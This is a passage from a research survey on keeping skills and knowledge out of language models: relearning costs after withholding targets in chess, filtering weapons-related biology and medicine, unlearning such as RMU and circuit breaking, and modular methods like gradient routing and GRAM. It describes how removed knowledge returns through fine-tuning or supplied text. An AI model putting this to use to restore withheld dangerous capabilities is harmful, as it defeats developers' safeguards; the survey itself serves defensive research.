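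In trained models the two rules were no longer equally hard. From the most advanced checkpoints at three model sizes, the permuted rule needed about 12 to 17 times as many tokens. The gap was smaller earlier in training, as these results for the 9.7-million-parameter model show:

| Chess tokens read before the targets returned | Cost of the real rule, compared with scratch | Saving on the real rule (C0/C1) | Permuted rule's cost, compared with the real rule's |
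|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 24% | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 145 million | 10.6% | 9 times | 2.5 times |
| 619 million | 0.79% | 127 times | 12.7 times |

We can use the last row to split C0/C1 into two factors. General training made the real rule 127 times easier to learn, but the permuted one only about 10 times easier. A factor of about 10 therefore reflects a general readiness to learn rules about these positions, and the remaining factor of about 13 is a head start on answering checks. Both factors grew during training.

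The permuted rule is not a fully neutral control, because an advanced model has to override its preference for sensible moves. People in Shiffrin and Schneider's letter-search experiment also took longer to learn the reversed task than the original. Some of the gap could therefore come from interference, in which case the factor of 10 understates general readiness. The gap also shrinks to about 3 times for the smallest model if the 30 steps of rising learning rate are counted for both rules. Neither point changes the main result, since a general gain in learning speed would have helped the model equally with both rules.

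### Why the cost falls as the model improves

The best predictor of the cost was how good an ordinary model would already be at the skill by that stage. Marosi and Antal take a fully trained model with the same background loss and measure how far its score lies above the level that counts as having learned the skill. They measure this surplus, s, in logits, where the logit of a probability p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. Once the surplus is positive, a single formula roughly fits their results for chess, web text and SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters:

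cost / cost from scratch ≈ 0.3 × 10^(−0.97s).

With no surplus, the never-taught model needs about 30% of the tokens that training from scratch requires. A surplus of one logit reduces this to about 3%, and two logits to about 0.3%. Individual results typically differed from the formula by a factor of about two, and the number of tokens needed fell more slowly for SMILES than for the other two. If the surplus is negative, an ordinary model at that stage could not do the task either, and the never-taught model first has to get better at everything else.

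Among models that scored near the bottom of the range on the withheld skill, the formula's surplus correctly predicted 85% of the time which of two models would need less training to learn it. Background loss was right 77% of the time. The score itself was right 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

In the first few steps after the targets returned, the models mainly learned which moves to rule out. Within eight steps, the probability that the 64-million-parameter model gave to moves that ignore the check fell from 48% to 14%. Its ranking of the legal replies hardly changed, because it was already good. But a model must learn more than to stop ignoring checks, because it learns parts of even this narrow skill separately. When the researchers taught a model 3,072 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked, the probability it gave to legal moves at knight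 checks rose from 57% to 90%. Where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability it gave to legal moves fell slightly, by as much as it did after training on ordinary moves.

Marosi and Antal also took the weight change that had taught the skill to a 64-million-parameter model at an early checkpoint and subtracted the change that the same number of ordinary training steps would have made. They added the remainder, about 1.5% of the size of the weights, to other checkpoints of the same run without further training. At later checkpoints, this raised the share of probability on legal moves from 37–48% to 58–65%. The increase was smaller at earlier checkpoints, and the change had no effect in a run from a different random seed. The change for the permuted rule soon stopped working at later checkpoints. Ordinary chess training seems to build and preserve something that helps the model apply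 the real rule but not an arbitrary one.

### Models that once had the skill

To measure C2, Marosi and Antal made fully trained models lose the skill in four ways. Two were forms of disuse, in which they continued training without the targets for 8 million or 64 million tokens. The other two were unlearning methods, gradient ascent on the replies to check (with ordinary training on everything else) and RMU. They stopped unlearning before background loss rose by more than 0.05 nats, the units of prediction error, so general damage should be small. They applied all four methods in 13 cases and compared each result with a never-taught model of the same size and similar background loss.

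Never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target level as models that had once had the skill. To allow for differences in starting score, this comparison counts a never-taught model's tokens only from the point where it reaches the other model's starting level. The range excludes the most extreme results. No ratio could be calculated for 26 of the 52 models that had lost the skill, because the preparatory steps on other chess positions had already brought them back to the target level when the withheld examples returned.

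The skill returned especially quickly after gradient ascent. Within 12 steps of training that included no replies to check, legal moves received 81% to 91% of the total probability these models gave to legal moves and moves that left the king in danger. In the never-taught models, that share changed by less than three percentage points. As with the facts that returned when a model learned other facts, the retraining could not have supplied the answers, so most of the skill must still have been in the weights.

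Results with SMILES show that a skill can remain even when retraining on other material does not bring it back. The skill was closing a ring of atoms by writing the correct digit. RMU lowered the probability of the correct digit to between 9% and 14%. During further training without examples of the skill, the probability fell to about 1%, and after 240 more steps it was still no higher than 9%. In a test that retrains only on other material, this would look like successful removal. But when training included the examples again, all the models that had once had the skill regained it within one to three steps. Models that had never been taught the skill needed about 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn it.

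Grammatical agreement in English, which means choosing between forms such as "is" and "are" to match the subject, was an exception. Among models with 300 million parameters, those never taught the skill needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as those that had once had it, so at the lower end they were slightly faster. Marosi and Antal point out that neither disuse nor gradient ascent brought the skill down to the never-taught level. The weakened models still chose the right form 61% to 74% of the time, while the never-taught models were at chance. Because the comparison starts both models from the same score, it skips the first part of the never-taught model's learning, where past experience might have helped most. A model that already reads English also learns agreement quickly. Never-taught models needed only about 2% of the tokens required from scratch, so there were fewer tokens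 to save through any remaining trace of the skill.

Chess models that had kept 3% of the replies to check as training targets later needed about a quarter as much training as those that had kept none. A developer who withholds nearly all the examples of a skill may get much less protection than one who withholds all of them.

### The three costs together

For the 9.7-million-parameter model at its most advanced checkpoint, C0 is 118 million tokens and C1 is 0.93 million. Dividing C1 by 5 to 20 puts C2 at 0.05 to 0.19 million, but this is only a rough estimate because the ratio comes from models matched on their starting scores. General chess training reduces the number of tokens needed by a factor of 127, and having once had the skill reduces it by another factor of 5 to 20. The skill was suppressed in the once-taught models, but models that had never had it also needed few tokens to learn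 it.

These ratios are imprecise, partly because C2 is only about one training step, or 0.13 million tokens. They also leave out the preparatory steps, which matter more when the learning is so short. Counting those steps reduces C0/C1 to between 13 and 32 and would bring C1/C2 much closer to 1, since every model went through the same preparation. The ratios are therefore a better measure of how much material on the skill a model needs than of total computation.

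The chess experiments also don't show whether unlearning harmed the ability to learn, because testing that requires teaching the unlearned models something new. The permuted rule would suit such a test, but Marosi and Antal taught it to models that had never learned to answer a check, not to models that had unlearned how.

### Capitals and Rust in larger models

To test whether the pattern holds beyond chess, Marosi and Antal trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text and withheld the targets that name a country's capital, while leaving the names in the input. They later restored the targets at six checkpoints in each of two runs and counted the tokens needed to reach a score of 0.20. Fully trained models finished at 0.33 and 0.39.

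| Training steps before the targets returned | First run, share of the tokens needed from scratch | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 12,817 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 8,192 | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| 5,793 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| 4,096, 2,896 and 2,048 | Not reached by about 36% | Not reached by about 36% |

The three early checkpoints failed because the models had not made enough general progress. Their background loss was still above the level at which an ordinary model reaches the same score. By the end of the attempt from step 4,096, that model had trained on about 1.67 billion tokens in total, roughly as many as an ordinary model needs to reach that score. Restoring the agreement targets, by contrast, worked from all six checkpoints with 2.7% to 5.6% of the training needed from scratch, since ordinary models learn agreement far earlier. A never-taught model may therefore be ready to learn one withheld skill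 but not another.

The control rule gave a similar result to the one in chess. Learning a scrambled assignment of capitals to countries took 1.3 times as many tokens as learning the true one when training started from scratch, but 12 times as many when it started from the last checkpoint. This is surprising for a list of facts, because knowing one capital is little help in learning another. The model had presumably learned from the surrounding text which cities and countries belong together, even though it had never had to name the capital.

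For the programming language Rust, the researchers removed documents instead of targets, so the model could not read the missing material either. A classifier cut Rust to about 3% of its normal share. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered one. When the filtered model was trained on ordinary text again, it closed half the gap after 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy, three quarters after 3.4%, and nine tenths after 13%.

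Two details make the recovery less dramatic. The filter had let through about 259,000 tokens of Rust, and counting them changes the three shares to 28%, 13% and 18%. Predicting terms is also easier than writing programs, and the filtered model relearned it sooner. On 212 small programming tasks, the filtered model's code compiled 18% of the time and the unfiltered model's 45%. After another 126 million tokens, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in predicting terms, but its code still compiled only 20% of the time. After 500 million tokens, its code compiled 37% of the time, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

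A cleaner test used 12 smaller models, with 20 million to 300 million parameters. The researchers had removed from the models' training data all the documents they could identify on astronomy, in Rust or in Chinese. Eleven of the models closed half of the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the material needed to learn from scratch, and this percentage did not depend on model size. Only one closed three quarters of the gap in the time allowed, so these results cover only the early part of the recovery.

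### How much of the network has to change

Marosi and Antal also taught chess models to answer a check while keeping most of the network fixed. Training only one of the upper layers, or only small adapters of rank 4 or 16, took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training every weight, but still less than 6% of the tokens needed from scratch. Under the same restrictions, the models often failed to learn the permuted rule at all, which suggests that a small change is enough only when the rest of the network already supports the skill.

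How quickly the models learned depended on which layers were trained. Training only the first layer of the 64-million-parameter model took 39 to 50 times as many tokens as training all of it, and smaller models did not reach the target level this way. The knowledge that supports learning is more spread out across the layers. When the researchers combined the lower layers of an early checkpoint with the upper layers of a late one, or the reverse, the combined model needed an amount of training between those of the two originals. In the speech models, the advantage of having once learned German was concentrated in the early layers, but that advantage was in relearning a lost skill, and it may not be stored in the same place as general support for learning a new one.

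This support also seems hard to remove by deleting one part of the network. Attacked squares influence king moves partly through a small set of directions in the activations. Removing those directions eliminated more than half of that influence but increased the training needed to learn to answer checks by only 2.9%. Either the network has other ways to represent the danger to the king, or training quickly builds a replacement.

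### Limits

Most of the evidence comes from small models and few runs. The chess models that lost the skill had at most 163 million parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter results come from two runs for capitals and one for Rust. The chess models that needed little training to learn the skill had also already read the withheld moves. Rathi and Radford found that a model relearned a subject with less material when they had only removed its words as training targets than when they had also hidden those words from the model, so C1 would probably be higher for a chess model that had never seen a check.

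Suppressing a subject during training can make it harder to learn later than never teaching it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed a subject repeatedly throughout a model's original training. At 1 billion parameters, the subject was then more than 20 times as hard to learn as it was for a model whose training had left it out.

The effect of model size is less certain. Marosi and Antal found that larger models needed less for the same surplus, and Rathi and Radford found that larger models regained a filtered subject with a smaller share of their original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the opposite trend in protein sequence models. They gave every model the same amount of original training, whereas Rathi and Radford's larger models had also trained for longer.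 If general progress makes a withheld skill easier to learn, the amount of training could matter as much as the number of parameters.

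## Medical and weapons-related biology left out of the training text

Marosi and Antal withheld replies to check and the names of capitals because those skills are easy to measure. Developers who release a model's weights have a more practical reason to withhold a subject, because anyone who downloads the weights can undo most unlearning by training the model further. Data filtering leaves the subject out of the training text, so later training should have less to bring back.

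Two studies tested this on a larger scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left biology related to weapons out of the training text, while Rathi and Radford left out medicine but kept biology. Both teams used fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used the WMDP biology questions, and Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show any truly dangerous ability.

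### Leaving out whole documents

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which a language model extracted from papers on the unwanted topics. The strong filter removes all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checks the flagged documents and removes only 4.96% of the total. On a test set of papers and web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

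O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model had the same amount of training.

The researchers also had to account for guessing, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original biology questions. They removed 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test, which shows the model no options and compares the probabilities it gives to each possible answer. Chance is 25% in both versions.

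| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance when the options were hidden. They scored about ten points above chance when the options were shown, either because some guessing tricks still worked or because the filter missed some of the knowledge. Their general scores hardly changed. The unfiltered model also knew little of this biology, since the researchers trained it only until it reached 50% on the original questions. The results therefore don't show how well the same filter would work in a model that learns more from its training text.

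O'Brien and colleagues next trained the models on 24,453 papers about the withheld topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on the forget set. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end.

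Training on Wikipedia articles showed an even clearer difference between circuit breaking and filtering. It quickly undid circuit breaking, even though the articles were not about the withheld biology, but did not change the filtered models' scores. As in the held-out-facts test, training restored only knowledge that had been hidden rather than left out of the training text.

The project's blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, claims only "resistance" for filtering, not "robustness", because any model would eventually learn the subject from enough good material. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute even the resistance. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they prove that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning, and in a short test on the *Deep Ignorance* models, the filtered model's advantage disappeared.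 The test covered only a small part of the 10,000 steps, so it is unclear how much of the longer-lasting gap it explains.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. They suspect the difference depends on how much precise knowledge a behaviour requires. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no specific knowledge to be abusive.

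### Removing single tokens

Medical information is scattered across text on other subjects. When Rathi and Radford labelled each token in a collection of educational web pages, only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of useful text and still leaves many short medical passages.

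They tried two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the input, but training doesn't correct the model's predictions of them, as with the replies to check in the chess models. Removal also replaces those tokens in the input with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

To express the effect as an amount of computing, Rathi and Radford measured each filtered model's prediction error on medical articles. They then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error:

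slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical error.

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Under that assumption, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with roughly 20 million parameters. One trained with document filtering would match an unfiltered model with about 330 million.

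The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also trained the models to chat and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge their answers to common health questions. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct. One model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and social media.

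In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training rather than at the beginning. Early exposure to a subject therefore has a lasting effect, even when most of the later text leaves it out.

Rathi and Radford also trained the chat models to decline health questions and answer everything else. On new questions, the token-removal model declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the other requests. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. So token removal had not stopped the model from learning a new rule about a subject it hardly knew. The researchers think it learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, which is a fairly easy task. In a separate test,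 small token-removal models were much worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease.

### Filtering compared with unlearning

Rathi and Radford also applied RMU to the unfiltered models, then trained all the models on medical articles until they predicted them as well as the original unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the removal model 13 times as many.

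Before this training, the RMU model had the highest medical error of all the models, at 10.73, about three times that of the token-removal model. That error fell steeply within a couple of training steps.

In the earlier notation, C2 is the training the RMU model needed and C1 is the training a filtered model needed, so C1/C2 could be 1.5 or 13 depending on which filtered model serves as the never-taught control. The document-filtered model is a poor control because it had learned to predict many medical passages in documents that the filter kept. Using it as the control would suggest that RMU had left only a small trace of medicine. The token-removal model had seen far less medicine, and comparison with it suggests that the trace was much larger. However, part of the factor of 13 may reflect extra training that the token-removal model needed just to become familiar with medical words.

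### A wider gap that takes a smaller share to close

Two of Rathi and Radford's results seem to conflict. Filtering put larger models further behind in medicine, but they also needed less medical training to catch up, as a share of their original training.

The slowdown measures how far behind a filtered model is when its original training ends. The gap widens with scale because unfiltered models keep improving at medicine as they get larger and train on more text, while filtered models improve much more slowly. Catching up is different because the filtered model then trains on concentrated medical text and can use everything else it has learned. The share is also a fraction of the original training, which increases with model size.

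Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical experiment and reported the number of tokens, which makes the two effects easier to separate. They trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows how much medical text each filtered model needed to match the unfiltered model's prediction error on medical articles.

| Parameters | Needed after document filtering | Per million tokens of original training | Needed after token removal | Per million tokens of original training |
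|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 58 | 160,000 tokens | 71 |
| 224 million | 120,000 tokens | 27 | 180,000 tokens | 40 |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens | 12 | 180,000 tokens | 17 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 tokens | 5 | 230,000 tokens | 11 |

After document filtering, the number of tokens fell only slightly while the original training grew ninefold, so the share fell to less than a tenth of its earlier value. After token removal, the larger models needed more tokens and still a smaller share. (Part of the last increase comes from a stricter filter, which removed 20% of tokens in the largest model and 15% in the others.)

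The number of tokens matters to someone with a limited collection of medical text, and by that measure token removal gave slightly more protection in larger models. The share is more useful for comparing the training needed to add the subject with the training needed for a new model. The share needed to add a withheld subject falls as models grow, which agrees with the chess results.

### Whether 300 million tokens is a lot

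The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps already has the equipment and knowledge to continue for thousands, at little extra cost.

The 24,453 papers are a large body of specialist text, though. They came from the WMDP project, whose datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Someone without such a collection would have to find and select the material, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. They also point out that nobody knows how the effort of building such a dataset relates to how well a model learns from it.

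About 100,000 tokens were enough for Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model to catch up, while 305 million were not enough in *Deep Ignorance*. The subjects and model sizes differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the two studies measured catching up differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which it can get better at by learning how such articles are usually written. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which a model can't answer from style alone. The filtered Rust model showed a similar difference between predicting terms and writing programs.

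The number of tokens needed to relearn a skill therefore applies only to the test that defines success. A model that passes its test after 100,000 tokens has not necessarily learned medicine from a few dozen articles, and a filtered model that needs 305 million may learn something useful before then.

### Reading the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model can also use missing knowledge without any change to its weights if someone puts the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of papers on the withheld topics. An expert should be able to answer each question without help, and a non-expert should find it easy after reading the abstract.

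The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt. Filtering had removed knowledge of the subject but not the ability to read about it, which is part of general capacity. EleutherAI suggests the small remaining difference may exist because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

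The test was easy because each abstract contained the answer. It shows that a filtered model can find a stated fact, but it doesn't show that the model could use a textbook to plan an experiment or notice that a source is wrong. The result matters in practice because search tools can automatically put the missing text in the prompt. But O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find dangerous information, a person could search for it directly, so the model may add little.

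Stopping a model from using what it reads requires a different kind of protection. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented the models from answering even when they were given the abstract. However, none of the combinations tested worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstracts.

This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could release one filtered model to everyone and give trusted users, such as medical researchers, access to a database of the missing material. The model could then help them without retraining.

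Token removal might weaken this ability more than document filtering does, because the model has never read most of the words. Rathi and Radford did not run an open-book test, but they noticed that their filtered models repeated medical words from a question and almost always used them wrongly. Those models were much smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, so their size could also explain the errors.

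### Working out a removed fact from other facts

A model may not need the missing information in its prompt if it can infer it. Suppose a model has unlearned where an actor was born, but still knows that she was born in the same hospital as her brother and that the hospital is in Leeds. It can then conclude that she was born in Leeds. More generally, if A and B together imply C, removing C achieves little unless the model also loses A, B or the ability to combine them. O'Brien and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024) for the related point that a model can provide harmful information without already knowing it.

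The argument works only for facts that follow from others, so it doesn't apply to the random birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught their models. Much scientific knowledge is also hard to infer. General principles may narrow down the possible results of an experiment, but someone usually has to run it to find out what happens. The argument is stronger for skills and rules. The chess models, for example, learned part of how to answer a check from positions with pinned pieces. Rosati and colleagues likewise note that when filtering removes examples of a task from training, harmless data and general features can still support that task.

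A model must also draw the inference. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did about as well as unfiltered models in ordinary school and college biology, but they scored near chance on the withheld topics when they could not compare the answer options. If those answers followed from ordinary biology, the filtered models did not work them out. This is weak evidence about more capable models, because these models had little knowledge to begin with and the test scored their answers directly instead of letting them reason step by step.

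Rathi and Radford think such reasoning could be a safeguard, because a model that has to work at length on a withheld subject produces more text for a monitoring system to check. But this helps only when the developer runs the model and can read its reasoning, so it offers no protection once someone has downloaded the weights.

If a model can infer a fact after unlearning it, the fact may still have been removed rather than merely suppressed, because a model that was never taught the fact could infer it from the same premises with the same reasoning ability. To prevent the inference, a developer would have to remove one of the premises or weaken the model's reasoning, and other tasks may depend on both. A developer therefore can't fully remove knowledge of this kind and leave everything else intact.

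### Training a model to resist one subject

A model trained on filtered text can still learn the missing subject later. Some researchers have tried to make one subject hard to learn while keeping the model useful for others. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", general models that would be harder to adapt to harmful uses. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed tamper-resistant training, which trains the model against a simulated attacker.

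O'Brien and colleagues report that, in later tests by two other groups, models with tamper-resistant training resisted fine-tuning poorly. The models also wrote less fluently and became worse at unrelated tasks, so the method fell short of both its aims. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison for these reasons and because it is expensive and delicate to run. They also conclude from earlier studies that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could undo existing methods in general.

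The researchers also tried teaching filtered models false information about the withheld biology. They had Claude rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the final stage of training. The models seemed to learn the real material slightly more slowly afterwards, but the method was not convincingly better than filtering alone. The false papers often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because they made the models familiar with the topic and better at guessing.

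Glarou and Jaggi had more success with the repeated suppression mentioned earlier. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. The table compares the results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. Added error is the increase in −log p for the correct answer, relative to the unfiltered model.

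| Method | Medical text needed to catch up | Added error, medical questions | Added error, biology questions | Added error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Document filtering with repeated suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

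Repeated suppression damaged biology less than RMU or token removal did, and it made medicine much slower to learn. RMU raised the error on medical questions even more, but the model then needed only a fourteenth as much text to catch up.

A variation on the method widened the gap between apparent and durable ignorance. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept one set of the optimiser's running averages for ordinary training and another for suppression. When they used a single set for both in a 224-million-parameter model, the error on medical articles rose about three times as much. But nearly all the extra error disappeared within the first few steps of retraining, and the model needed less medical text to catch up. Its predictions of biology text also became far worse.

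The advantage of repeated suppression over filtering alone grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters to a factor of 20 at 1.03 billion. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that larger models separate medicine from neighbouring subjects earlier in training, which would let gradient ascent act on medicine while disturbing other subjects less. Starting suppression later made medicine even harder to learn, but at 521 million parameters it also did more damage to biology.

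These gains are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, since two million tokens are 0.01% of the largest model's original training. The researchers also trained each model from only one random seed. The advantage depends on the measure as well. When they continued the medical training for longer, the suppressed model was no worse at medical questions than the token-removal model.

It is also unclear whether such a model resists learning only the chosen subject or other subjects too, because Glarou and Jaggi did not test how quickly it could learn an unrelated one. The small errors in other subjects make broad damage less likely but don't rule it out.

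Filtering and repeated suppression both depend on labels. Maiwald and colleagues note that developers of biological models have already left out viral material, and for such models the boundary may be fairly clear. It is harder to draw in ordinary text. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, though a stricter filter could compensate, with some loss of ability in other subjects. In repeated suppression, a harmless document with the wrong label is left out of training, and the model is also trained against it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives the difficulty of labelling so much text as a reason to instead collect the unwanted knowledge in a part of the network that developers can delete.

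## Modules set aside during training and deleted afterwards

Filtering produces a single model with a fixed set of skills. A company that wanted to give a vetted laboratory a model with advanced virology skills, and everyone else the same model without those skills, would have to train two models. Some researchers instead train one model on everything, but direct what it learns about a chosen subject into a part they can delete later. Years of practice seem to create such a part for reading in the human brain, but in an ordinary neural network different skills tend to share neurons, so the developer has to impose the separation.

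### Choosing which weights learn from which text

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic technique. Ordinary training runs an example forward through the network, then sends an error signal backwards to update the weights. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass, multiplying the signal along each connection by a number α that depends on the example. An α of 1 allows ordinary learning and an α of 0 blocks it. The whole network can therefore help to predict a sentence about viruses while only a chosen part learns from it.

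In one test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and rebuilt the images from it. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. A second network given only the half for 5 to 9 could rebuild those digits, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The separation depended on the routing, since a code that an ordinary network learned from only one set of digits also worked well for the other set.

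Cloud and colleagues then applied routing to a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to make it unlearn stories that mention forests or trees. They added neurons to some layers, routed words from those stories to the added neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. When they labelled every such story, filtering withstood retraining best, and routing was only about as good as RMU after correcting the comparison for general damage to the model. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering, although it also made the model worse at other stories.

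The researchers attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the added neurons have useful features for a subject, those features also help to predict unlabelled text on it. This reduces the error, so the other weights have less to learn. In a larger model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in the activations, and the words "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" came to align with that position too. Absorption makes up for missing labels, but it could also draw related knowledge that a developer wants to keep into the part that is deleted.

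Early gradient routing badly damaged general prediction as well as the target skill. In a model with 700 million parameters, deleting the neurons for virology raised prediction error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on web text and on two virology documents, the increases had shrunk to 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text. Some of the damage was therefore specific to virology, but retraining on two documents is a weak test of whether the model can relearn the skill.

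### Training the model to work without the module

Shilov and colleagues reduced this damage in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a variant called selective gradient masking. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the learning signal as it passed through neurons, which also distorted the signal reaching earlier layers. The new method calculates every weight change normally, then discards the changes to general weights. According to *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on such methods, this allows routing in more layers with less harm. The second change is to switch the module off during some of the training on general text, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.

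The researchers tested how much knowledge still leaks into the general weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, setting aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text the model read, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the Spanish heads and neurons, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. The share was higher in smaller models. However, English and Spanish share fairly little vocabulary, and leakage could be greater between closely related subjects.

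A harder test was to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers retrained several versions until each predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

| Version | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Biology articles filtered out | 85 million tokens |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment filtered out | 92 million tokens |
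| Biology module deleted | 92 million tokens |

The filtered versions are the never-taught control, so C1/C2 is about 7 for RMU and about 1 for the deleted module. The method slowed general learning by 5% to 6%, and the slightly weaker model that resulted explains part of the module's good result. When the researchers compared the model with the module deleted to filtered models that were equally good at other subjects, its recovery eventually matched that of the model with only biology articles removed.

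The amounts are large compared with those in the chess experiments. Biology made up 3.7% of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million, so a model without it needed roughly two thirds of the original biology data to catch up. These models had to match a fully trained model, while the chess models only had to become modestly competent.

### How GRAM works

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects in one model. They call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, and it has four steps:

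1. Before training, the developer adds groups of extra neurons to every layer, one group per subject. All the groups for one subject together form its module.
2. When the model reads text on virology, the general weights and the virology module both help to predict it. Training always updates the module, but it updates the general weights only some of the time.
3. When the model reads general text, training updates the general weights. It sometimes also switches on and updates a random module, so that the model works well on general text whichever modules are present.
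4. After training, the developer deletes a module, or switches it off, to remove the subject.

In each layer, the extra neurons join the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Its output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the general part, each other Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The general part is always on.

*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's summary of research it collaborated on, simplifies the second step by describing the general weights as frozen. In the main experiments, those weights were also updated on 30% of the batches on a chosen story topic and half of the batches on real specialist subjects. Roland and colleagues allowed this because some of what the model learns from virology papers is useful elsewhere.

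### Measuring performance in training time

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary baseline model on everything and record its prediction error on each subject as training goes on. For any other model, they find the point at which the baseline had the same error:

compute ratio = baseline training needed to reach the model's error / baseline training needed to reach its own final error.

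A model with a ratio of 0.5 on virology predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did halfway through training. The researchers fit the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α) to the baseline's error L after s training steps, then invert it to find the step at which the baseline's error equals the model's. Extending the curve past the end of training allows ratios above 1. Rathi and Radford's slowdown for filtered models is similar to the reciprocal of this ratio.

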